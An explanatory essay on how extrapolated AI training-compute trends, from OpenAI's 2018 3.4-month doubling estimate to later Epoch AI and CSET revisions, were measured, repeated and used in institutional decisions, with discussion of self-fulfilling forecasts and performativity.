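# How extrapolated compute growth has shaped decisions in AI institutions

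## What is a compute trend, and what does it mean to act on one?

A compute trend is an estimate of how fast the amount of calculation that goes into AI systems has grown. Researchers usually state it as a yearly multiple or as the number of months the amount takes to double. "Compute" means both the calculation itself and the hardware capacity to do it. Since 2018, AI companies, investors and governments have cited such estimates as grounds for raising money, changing a company's legal form, ordering data centers and writing rules. Whether the estimates influenced those decisions is a separate question from whether they were accurate.

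A measurement is also distinct from the conclusions people draw from it and from what they then do. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a short analysis, measures the computation behind a selection of well-known AI results. The analysis concludes from this that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but warns that past trends do not settle how long growth will last. A later addendum advises policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research. The measurement cannot show whether it led any policymaker to take that advice.

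### Units

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does its task well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute excludes inference, which is running the finished model for its users. In 2018, inference took most of the total compute, as OpenAI noted.

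OpenAI counted the compute used to train each model for two reasons. It judged that this number was more likely than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data center to track how powerful the best models were. Compute was also the only one of the three drivers of AI progress it named (better algorithms, data and compute) that could readily be counted. A compute trend therefore follows only one input to AI progress, chosen partly because it is easy to measure.

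Because training runs involve so many operations, OpenAI counted them in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, just as a kilowatt-hour is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. It equals 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of OpenAI's graph, took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 230,000 petaflop/s-days. A machine running at one petaflop per second would need more than 600 years to do that much work.

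Hardware capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. On the same dashboard, training compute for the largest language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, so "compute growth" is ambiguous unless the writer names the quantity.

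### Growth rates and doubling times

On an ordinary graph, a quantity that quadruples every year looks nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same number, that curve becomes a straight line. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is C = C₀ × g^t. Taking logarithms gives log C = log C₀ + t × log g, a line with slope log g. With base-ten logarithms, the slope is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that compute gains each year.

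The annual growth factor g and the doubling time T, in months, express the same growth rate. A year contains 12/T doublings, so g = 2^(12/T) and T = 12/log₂ g.

| Doubling time | Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1.06 | about 205,000 |
| 6 months | 4x | 0.60 | 1,024 |
| 9 months | 2.5x | 0.40 | about 100 |
| 24 months | 1.4x | 0.15 | 5.7 |

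The top row is the rate OpenAI reported for the years after 2012. The bottom row is the usual form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When growth is fast, rounding alone can matter. OpenAI described its trend as roughly a factor of ten each year, which is a fair approximation of 11.5 for a single year. Over five years, however, tenfold growth each year gives a factor of 100,000, about half of what the 3.4-month doubling time gives.

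### Fitting window and horizon

To estimate a growth rate, a researcher chooses a set of models, plots each one's training compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date, and fits a straight line to the points. The fitting window is the range of past dates that the points cover. The horizon is how far the line extends past the last point.

If the largest model today took 10^25 FLOP to train, growth of 4x a year would put the largest model in five years at about 10^28 FLOP (1,024 times as much), and growth of 5x a year would put it at about 3 × 10^28 (3,125 times as much). Both rates fall within the 4-5x range that Epoch AI recommended after analyzing models released up to May 2024, so two planners using the same study could make forecasts that differ threefold. After one year, their forecasts would differ by only 25%. In general, the ratio between two such forecasts is (g₁/g₂)^h,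 where g₁ and g₂ are the annual growth factors and h is the horizon in years.

An error in the starting point, unlike an error in the slope, does not grow with the forecast horizon. If today's model took twice the estimated compute and the slope is right, the forecast is too low by a factor of two at every horizon. OpenAI aimed to estimate each training run's compute only to within a factor of two or three. That is tolerable for a point on a graph that spans many orders of magnitude, but the slope has to be much more accurate.

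The precision of a growth estimate depends heavily on the period it covers. Epoch AI found that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Using only models released after February 2022, it found a similar rate of 4.4x, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. Over five years, the low end of that interval compounds to about 8x and the high end to about 229,000x. Small samples also produce wide intervals. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimates a doubling time of 7.2 months based on seven record-setting models from 2009 to 2016, with an interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months. That corresponds to annual growth of anywhere from 2x to nearly 15x.

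A trend fitted to a longer period is steadier, but it can hide a real change in the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew about 6x in 2023, when the industry rushed to buy Nvidia's H100, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A supplier that extended the 2023 rate for two years would have expected quarterly sales to rise 36-fold, while the later rate gives about a sixfold rise.

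The growth trend also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI estimated the trend a forecaster would have found using only data from before GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of mid-2020. Training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models, a broad class that includes highly cited and widely used systems, and 6.9x a year for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Extrapolated from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to the month of GPT-4's release, those rates give roughly 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate of GPT-4's actual training compute lies between them, so the method did not fail, but the forecasts were already almost ninefold apart after less than three years and would have been 47-fold apart after five.

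There is a general theory of how such errors grow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took yearly cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, placed themselves at each past date in turn, and forecast the later costs as if they did not know them. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and that shocks persist. Ordinary line-fitting assumes instead that each departure from the line is temporary. On their assumption the expected squared error, measured in units of the squared size of a typical yearly shock, is

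(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes in the fitting window and τ is the horizon in years. The τ inside the bracket comes from shocks piling up, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the underlying rate perfectly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate, and a longer window shrinks it. The fraction in front is a penalty for having to estimate the size of the shocks as well. For a technology as noisy as transistors (a typical yearly shock of 0.24 in natural logarithms), a five-year window and a five-year horizon imply a typical error of a factor of 2.9. A fifteen-year window brings it down to about 2.

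Farmer and Lafond concluded that long-run cost trends sometimes break, but not so often or so badly as to make forecasting useless. This supports extrapolation, but the support is weaker for training compute. Their 53 data series measure costs per unit, while training compute is a quantity. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, and training compute has grown faster than almost anything in the sample improved. Finally, the confidence interval that Epoch AI puts around a growth rate covers only error in the slope, not future shocks.

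A further difference, which matters more for institutions, is that training compute rises only when somebody pays for a larger run. OpenAI attributed the growth it measured mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The trend line therefore reflects purchases, and the people making those purchases can see it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

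The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a solvent, well-run bank in 1932 whose depositors believe a rumor that it is failing and ruin it by withdrawing their money. He contrasted this with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior in a way that makes the prophecy false. Ortmann's *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* gives an example in which an epidemiologist announces that each infected person is infecting more than one other, and citizens then change their habits and governments impose restrictions. If those measures work, the announcement stops being true.

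People who act on a compute forecast could make it come true, which would make it self-fulfilling, or make it fail, which would make it self-defeating. A company that expects its rivals' training runs to quadruple each year may order enough chips to keep up, and the next company may take that order as evidence that the growth will continue. A government alarmed by the same forecast may restrict large runs, slowing growth below what was forecast.

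Merton required that the belief be false at the outset. That condition is hard to apply here, because nobody could have said in 2018 whether "training compute will go on growing tenfold a year" was true or false. The answer depended on what buyers had yet to do. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, instead considers what would have happened under a different belief. Somebody believes that Y is p and acts on the belief, and the action makes Y become p. The sequence is self-fulfilling if a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, teaches her better and sees her excel. He has fulfilled a prophecy only if she would have done poorly had he thought her mediocre. If she would have excelled anyway, his belief was accurate but did not cause her success.

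Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of those involved misunderstand the process and think their belief simply reflected reality. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know why this works, so he excludes the case. By that standard, an industry that knowingly spends to stay on a published curve would not qualify either. The condition seems too strict for studying institutions, since a forecast that people knowingly fulfil has still caused the spending.

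In Biggs's account of investment bubbles, early investors in a worthless scheme receive high returns because later investors' money pays them. These returns attract more investors until the scheme collapses, so the belief in high returns is self-fulfilling for a while, then fails. The parallel with compute is limited, since data centers do produce something, but it separates two predictions that are often made together. Spending can fulfil the forecast that compute will grow without fulfilling the forecast that the spending will be profitable.

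The closest study of a quantitative model that changed its own subject comes from finance. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) examines the Chicago Board Options Exchange, where traders buy and sell options, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. Formulas for pricing options came to fit the prices there well. MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formulas helped create this fit rather than uncovering an existing pattern. Traders used the theory to look for mispriced options, which pulled prices toward it, and markets also changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate.

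MacKenzie later sorted such cases into grades, which Mäki's *Performativity* (2013) quotes. In "generic" performativity, people in the economy use a theory or a set of data. In "effective" performativity, that use has some effect. In "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, the use makes the world more like the theory describes, and in counterperformativity it makes the world less like that. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* stresses that counterperformativity is more than a model failing to fit, because using the model undermines its own assumptions. The grades apply fairly well to compute. A chart in a board presentation is generic use. If the board orders more chips because of the chart, the use is effective, and if such orders keep compute on its trend line, it is Barnesian.

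The claim that theories shape markets can be too weak or too strong. Healy (2006), reviewing the idea, points out that markets are made of human action anyway, so finding that people "perform" them may be finding very little. MacKenzie himself describes the opposite extreme, that any formula would come true if important enough people proposed it, as crude. Mäki objects that talk of theories shaping economies hides the causal process. People shape economies by learning a theory, being persuaded by it, calculating with it and investing, and each of those steps may or may not happen. Claims about compute trends should identify these steps too, because saying that an estimate drove a decision means that particular people took them.

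### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to show whether they did. They concern timing, citation, sensitivity to the growth rate, and rival explanations.

To have influenced a decision, an estimate must have come before the institution settled on its course, which may have happened months before any announcement. This test can only rule out influence, because an estimate can precede a decision without causing it.

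The documents behind the decision should also cite the estimate, or at least the growth it describes. Minutes and internal memos from the time are better evidence than later speeches, because people find reasons for what they already wanted to do. Biggs raises this problem with one of Merton's examples, the claim that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them less intelligent. The belief may have been a rationalization for hostility, in which case changing it would have changed nothing. An estimate can also have influence when the people citing it don't believe it. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025) describes research on law school rankings, which administrators and funders respond to although none of them thinks the rankings measure quality accurately. Similarly, a company might show investors a growth curve because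 they find it credible, whatever its own engineers think. The curve would then have had an influence through the investors' beliefs.

The most telling test is whether the decision would change with the assumed growth rate, because documents can sometimes be used to answer this version of Biggs's question about the alternative belief. Suppose a company sizes a data center for the models it expects to train in three years. At 4x a year it needs 64 times its present capacity, and at 2.5x about 16 times. If the planning papers show the chip order rising and falling with the assumed rate, the trend shaped the order. If the company would have bought every chip it could get under either assumption, the trend did not set the size, however often the papers mention it. The same test can be applied to rules. A legal threshold set at 100 times the compute of today's largest model would first cover a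 model in a little over three years at 4x and in five years at 2.5x, so a legislator who cared when that would happen had to assume some growth rate.

Finally, other explanations for the decision have to be weaker. Customer demand, cheap capital, a competitor's announcement or a wish to be biggest could each produce a large order without an extrapolated trend. Biggs describes how economic historians handle a similar problem with bank runs. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its failure, and treat panic as plausible where those do not. The weakness of this approach is that it counts any cause the historian failed to measure as panic. A compute trend can likewise look decisive only because nobody has published the other reasons. Often the trend will have been one reason among several. It may have determined the size of an order that the company was going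 to place anyway, or brought forward by a year a rule that legislators already wanted.

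## How did OpenAI arrive at a doubling time of 3.4 months?

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published the analysis behind the 3.4-month figure on May 16, 2018, in a blog post by its researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The post, *AI and compute*, was built around a chart headed "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero".

### Fifteen results

The chart has only fifteen points. OpenAI included results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to estimate that compute. The sample therefore mixes image recognition, speech recognition, translation and game playing, and it leaves out work that companies did not publish. Amodei and Hernandez thought that unpublished commercial systems might already be running at the scale of their largest examples.

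These criteria left room for judgment. The chart includes DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days. That hardly seems like a lot for its time, since AlexNet had used about two hundred times as much the year before. An appendix lists important work that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than a leading image recognizer had needed in 2014. The chart follows the published experiments that used the most compute, and typical research could have followed a quite different trend.

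### Two ways of counting

Amodei and Hernandez gave every operation the same weight, whatever its numerical precision. They ignored ensembles, in which researchers train several copies of a model and combine the answers. They estimated the operations a training run actually performed, which were far fewer than the chips could have performed at their rated peak.

Where a paper described the model fully, they counted from the design:

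operations = (multiply-adds per example) × 2 × 3 × (examples) × (passes through the data)

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network produces an answer, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much computation. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and training ran 1.2 million images through it 90 times. With these rounded inputs, the total is 4.9 × 10^17 operations, or 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. The post gives 0.0054, presumably from unrounded inputs.

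Where the description was too thin for that, they worked from the hardware:

petaflop/s-days = (number of chips) × (peak speed in petaflops) × (days) × (utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs) and 17% for ordinary processors, based on their own experience. AlexNet was trained for between five and six days on two GPUs rated at 0.00158 petaflops each, so this method gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × ⅓ = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% above the other method.

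The two methods did not always agree so closely. For Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which one network designs others, they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. For DeepSpeech2, a speech recognizer, they gave 0.30 and 0.25, but only because Amodei and Hernandez assumed 50% utilization in that case; their usual one-third would have given about 0.16. The weakest estimate is for Google's neural translation system. Its published training run used about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, but the version Google deployed was trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, with one pass through it instead of ten. That implies 10 to 100 times more compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied 2.5 by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and plotted 79.

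OpenAI checked most of its compute estimates with the people who had trained the models. It stated a margin of error of a factor of two or three, but an error of that size in any single estimate has little effect on the doubling time. If the estimate for AlphaGo Zero were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time measured from AlexNet would change only to 3.1 or 3.6 months.

### The headline, the correction and the addendum

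The 300,000x figure is the ratio of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to AlexNet's. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught Go program from Google-owned DeepMind. Dividing by AlexNet's 0.0054 gives about 344,000, or a little more than 18 doublings. The 3.4 months comes instead from the slope of the best-fitting line through all the points.

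OpenAI first published a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which compared this with 18 months for Moore's law and added that an 18-month doubling would have produced only a 12x increase. The caption under the same chart put the fitted line at 3.43 months, which rounds to 3.4. OpenAI has since added a correction note and changed the sentence to give 3.4 months, a two-year Moore's law and a 7x increase. The change to Moore's law altered the comparison more than the change to the trend did. The tenth of a month still matters when the trend is extrapolated, because over five years compute grows by a factor of about 145,000 if it doubles every 3.5 months and about 205,000 if it doubles every 3.4. A sample of fifteen estimates is too small to distinguish those two rates.

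In November 2019 OpenAI added results from 1959 to 2012, beginning with the perceptron, an early neural network. It found that compute had doubled about every two years over that period, and it split the history of machine learning into two eras at 2012. The earlier era includes only about ten results, and OpenAI aimed for estimates of the right order of magnitude because the papers often omitted hardware details. It cautioned that strong conclusions were difficult to draw from these data alone.

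OpenAI also observed that "AI winters", the periods when funding collapsed, had little visible effect on the compute used by learning systems. But the data cannot show much about AI investment in general, because the addendum excludes expert systems (programs built from rules that specialists supply), which attracted much of the money in the earlier boom.

In Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, a podcast interview, Hernandez attributed the 2012 break in the trend to AlexNet, which beat hand-built image recognizers by so much that people could foresee commercial uses. He added that money and machines could move into the field faster than newly trained researchers could, because gaming computers and cloud data centers already held many suitable chips. If he is right, part of the growth after 2012 came from using existing hardware,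 which could happen only once, and this matters for anyone extrapolating the later trend.

### How the result depends on its endpoint

A simple check that doesn't rely on the fitted line is to calculate the doubling time from AlexNet (September 2012) to each later result. If compute grew N-fold in M months, the doubling time is M / log₂ N months.

| Last model | Published | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet | Implied doubling time |
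|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception (image recognition) | October 2016 | 5.0 | 930x | 5.0 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 22 | 4,100x | 4.2 months |
| Google's neural translation | September 2016 | 79 | 14,600x | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 344,000x | 3.3 months |

Ending the trend at Xception gives a doubling time of five months, or growth of about 5.3x a year. Ending it a year later at AlphaGo Zero gives 3.3 months, or about 12x a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by roughly 4,000 and the second by roughly 275,000. Compute rose 372-fold in the twelve months between those two models, doubling every six weeks, which nobody would have proposed as a lasting rate. The slower rate, 5.3x a year, happens to be close to Epoch AI's current figure of 5x for language models.

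The three results from late 2016 came out within about two months of one another, but they imply doubling times from 3.5 to 5 months. Xception has the lowest compute of the three, so it implies the slowest growth. The translation system gives almost exactly OpenAI's figure, but only with the guessed factor of 32. Without that factor, it would imply about 5.4 months.

A fitted line is steadier than a comparison of two points, but it has a weakness of the same kind. Its slope is

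Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is a result's date, yᵢ the logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. A result counts in proportion to its distance from the average date, so the earliest and latest ones have the most pull. After 2016 the chart has three points: an OpenAI program that played the video game Dota, AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero, which came from the same line of work at DeepMind. At the other end, the very low DQN estimate drags the left side of the line down and makes it steeper.

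The post gives a worked-out figure for eleven of the fifteen results, and Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero makes twelve. A least-squares line through those twelve, dated by publication month, has a doubling time of about 3.3 months. Dropping either DQN or AlphaGo Zero lengthens it to a little over 3.6 months, and dropping both lengthens it to 4.1. Compute was therefore growing far faster than Moore's law under any reasonable choice of points, but the exact rate depends on that choice. Over five years, doubling every 3.3 months produces about 12 times as much growth as doubling every 4.1 months.

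One straight line may also not describe the period well, since Amodei and Hernandez themselves divided it into stages. From 2012 to 2014 most researchers used one to eight GPUs, because they lacked the means to train on many at once. From 2014 to 2016 large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and spreading the data over more chips brought diminishing returns. After that, new methods such as very large batches and automated architecture search allowed runs to use more chips, at least for some applications. AlphaGo Zero benefited from this last advance, and another like it depended on finding further ways to use chips in parallel.

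### What Amodei and Hernandez forecast

OpenAI forecast only that the trend could continue for "several more years" if there was enough economic incentive. It gave no specific number of years or probability. In support, it noted that start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI and that researchers could combine several of the new methods of parallel computation. But it expected cost to eventually limit how many chips anyone used, and physics to limit how efficient each chip became. It thought preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018 was worthwhile as long as the trend lasted.

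Cost was the least developed part of OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, and concluded that absolute limits remained "far away". That was true in dollars but much less so in years, since $5 million growing tenfold annually passes $1 trillion in a little over five years if chips do not get cheaper.

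Two months later, Carey calculated how long the trend could continue. The cost of computation had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so a 3.5-month doubling in compute meant that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a private company could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years before an experiment cost $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could sustain it for five to six years before the cost reached 1% of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. A thousandfold gain from specialized chips would extend the trend by another three or four years. Carey made an error in converting the growth rate that puts these limits a few months too late, but it doesn't affect the argument. Carey treated all the dates as upper bounds, because the trend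 could stop earlier if the research proved less useful than its backers hoped.

### How others repeated it

Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, was the first to extend the forecast. On June 26, 2018, six weeks after the post, he told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that OpenAI expected the doubling to continue for the next five years on proven hardware. Carey called this prediction bold. Brockman compared the growth so far to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and said five more years would be like increasing it to 100 million years. The second figure assumes that the 3.5-month doubling time holds for all five years. At that rate, the largest training run of 2023 would have used about 270 million petaflop/s-days, more than a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

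Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, was more careful. He wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but promised only "substantial increases in compute" each year for at least five years, which almost any growth would satisfy. He also thought it unwise to be too confident either way about whether compute would be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Asked how workers could train for jobs that were changing so fast, he told the committee, "I don't think we have much ability to change the timeline". But the growth had depended on researchers' willingness to pay for larger runs, so the timeline was partly a matter of choice.

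Press accounts repeated the growth rate but were imprecise about the period it covered. IPWatchdog (2018), a patent law news site, reported from the hearing that compute had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. Brockman had given the same three numbers in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). These numbers are inconsistent, because six years of doubling every 3.5 months would have multiplied compute by about 1.6 million. The 300,000-fold increase had taken just over five years. MIT Technology Review's *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster than ever before* (2019) spread it over "the last seven years", which would mean a doubling time of 4.6 months. It did note that the chart lacked recent systems such as Google's language model BERT and OpenAI's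 GPT-2. *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, is more exact and gives a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

Some readers took the figure as a measure of AI performance. A December 2019 blog post presented it under the title *AI Performance Now Exceeds Moore's Law Rates*, although Amodei and Hernandez had measured compute and no one had shown that performance doubled every 3.4 months. Because compute is an input, the same data support a gloomier reading. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that anyone surprised by the growth in compute should conclude that each unit of it had produced less progress than they had thought, and that progress would slow when the money ran out. He noted that people in other fields generally take fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. He rounded the doubling time to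 three months, which implies 16x a year instead of 11.5x.

By 2020 Hernandez regarded the result as a "modest update" toward faster AI progress, and he told Koehler that it did not establish whether compute mattered more than data or algorithms. He considered its implications much clearer for people with a particular decision to make. He thought that governments should give academics large amounts of compute, because the gap between universities and industrial laboratories was widening, and that the head of a chip company such as Nvidia could show the graph to investors as evidence of demand.

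## How did later measurements revise the estimate?

OpenAI's chart ended in December 2017. Researchers who added later systems to it found slower growth. They disagreed about whether growth had really slowed or OpenAI had measured it at an unusual moment.

### The record stalls

In a February 2021 post, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled after OpenAI published its analysis. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and four colleagues summarize the argument in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. By Lyzhov's count, GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive of 2017. That implies a doubling time of well over two years.

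Doubling times calculated from record holders alone are sensitive to the compute estimates used. A 1.5-fold rise over the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 gives a doubling time of about 53 months. If GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and AlphaGo Zero 1,860, the rise is nearly twofold and the doubling time falls to 32 months. Comparing only record holders also misses fast growth among smaller models. In Epoch AI's database, OpenAI's GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in February 2019, and GPT-3 took about 160 times as much fifteen months later. Language models were catching up with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had trained with an exceptional amount of compute.

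Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (September 2021) re-estimated the growth rate from a broader set of 57 systems dating from 1957 onward, 45 of them from 2012 or later. Heim chose systems that were important publications, had many citations or held a record on a common benchmark. From 2012 to mid-2021, their training compute doubled every 6.2 months, which is 3.8x a year, about a third of OpenAI's annual factor.

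Heim then limited the data to the period OpenAI had studied, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, and got a doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for that period, and nearly all of the difference came from later systems. Heim's data included 28 systems from after AlphaZero, and only three of them (DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, Google's chatbot Meena, and GPT-3) used more compute than AlphaGo Zero. When a reader asked what explained the gap, Heim guessed that it came from both different selection criteria and a real slowdown. Heim warned against assuming that the old rate would return, but declined to predict that new models would stop using more compute.

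### More than a hundred systems

Sevilla, Heim and their colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems for their 2022 paper, eight times as many as OpenAI had used. Each system had to learn from data, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Recent papers had not had time to gather citations, so the team chose systems from 2020 onward by judgment. They also excluded a few systems that had used unusually little compute for their time. To get confidence intervals, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

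Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months for most systems, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 4 to 9 months. A separate group of 16 very large systems began to appear in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. Their compute started two to three orders of magnitude above that of the other systems and doubled more slowly, about every 10 months.

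The weakest part of the analysis is how it separates large systems from the rest. The team picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced that selection. When it tested other thresholds, the doubling time for large systems stayed between 10 and 12 months. The team also said it was "not confident" in the distinction.

The paper compares its results directly with OpenAI's. For 31 systems from September 2012 to December 2017, the team found a doubling time of 3.7 months (interval 2.8 to 6.2), which agrees with OpenAI's estimate and Heim's refit. For 62 systems from December 2017 to February 2022, it found 4.5 months. But a single trend line fitted to both periods gives 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone.

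The line fitted to the earlier systems reaches about 10^21 FLOP at the end of 2017, while the line fitted to the later ones starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. This gap reflects a change in the sample rather than a real fall in training compute. The earlier sample ended with a cluster of compute-intensive game-playing systems, and the later one began with a mixture of ordinary systems. Part of the revision in doubling time from 3.4 months to about 6 therefore reflects which systems researchers counted.

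Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. Either a single trend had slowed slightly after 2017, or OpenAI had fitted one line through both ordinary systems and exceptional projects. They preferred the second, because separate trends fitted the years after 2017 better and because they saw the large projects as a sharp departure in funding. The rough cost estimates they cite support the point about funding: $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 matched AlphaGo Zero's compute at a fraction of the cost, so the record for training compute stalled partly because DeepMind had spent so much on Go.

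### What the old trend would have cost

In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET assumed the 3.4-month doubling and calculated its cost. At Google's advertised cloud rates, one petaflop/s-day on its TPU chips cost about $450, so GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed. A model on the trendline at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million.

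Lohn and Musser then compared later points on the line with large public projects. The cost of one training run would match that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022, the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and a peak year of the Apollo program (about $450 billion in today's economy) by October 2024. It would exceed U.S. gross domestic product in June 2026.

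Cheaper chips hardly change these dates. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 48 months, the cost of keeping up with the trend doubles every 1/(1/3.4 − 1/48) = 3.7 months instead of 3.4. Lohn and Musser found that this would delay the date when the cost reaches GDP by only five months, to November 2026. Even a doubling every two years would delay it only to May 2027. Chip supply set a similar limit. By December 2025 a single model would have needed every accelerator in every data center for three years, and a tenfold error in their count of accelerators would have moved that date by only a year.

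Lohn and Musser expected the 3.4-month doubling trend to break within two or three years if it had not already, and their own figures show that it had. They wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3, but they also estimated that GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which over 92 months means a doubling every 4.8 months. Their trendline predicted that the largest model at GPT-3's release would take 20,000 petaflop/s-days, but GPT-3 took about 3,600.

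Lohn and Musser's policy advice went further than their calculation could support. They concluded that future progress would depend far more on algorithms and skilled people than on outspending rivals on compute. Growth of 11.5x a year was unaffordable, but companies might still have been able to pay for growth of 4x or 5x. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that compute for the largest models was still growing in the early 2020s, though more slowly.

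In the same report, Lohn and Musser made a much more accurate forecast without using the trendline. They used OpenAI's equations relating model size to training compute, and estimated that a GPT-4 one hundred times larger than GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days to train. Epoch AI later estimated that the real GPT-4 took about half that. Lohn and Musser's accuracy was partly luck, since they had to guess the model's size.

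### The bend around 2018

Epoch AI grew out of the work on the 2022 dataset, and in 2024 it repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It recommended summarizing the trend as growth of 4-5x a year, or a doubling every five to six months. Among models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when released, compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x.

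However, a single straight line does not fit those frontier models well. Epoch AI compared it with a line that bends once, two lines separated by a jump, and a curve that keeps accelerating. It used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters; lower scores are better. With the two AlphaGo outliers removed, the straight line scored 222, the bent line 201.5 and the two lines with a jump 203. The bent line outperformed the straight one in all 1,000 resamples. The accelerating curve did much worse than the other three. The best-fitting bend was in January 2018, with an interval from late 2016 to August 2019.

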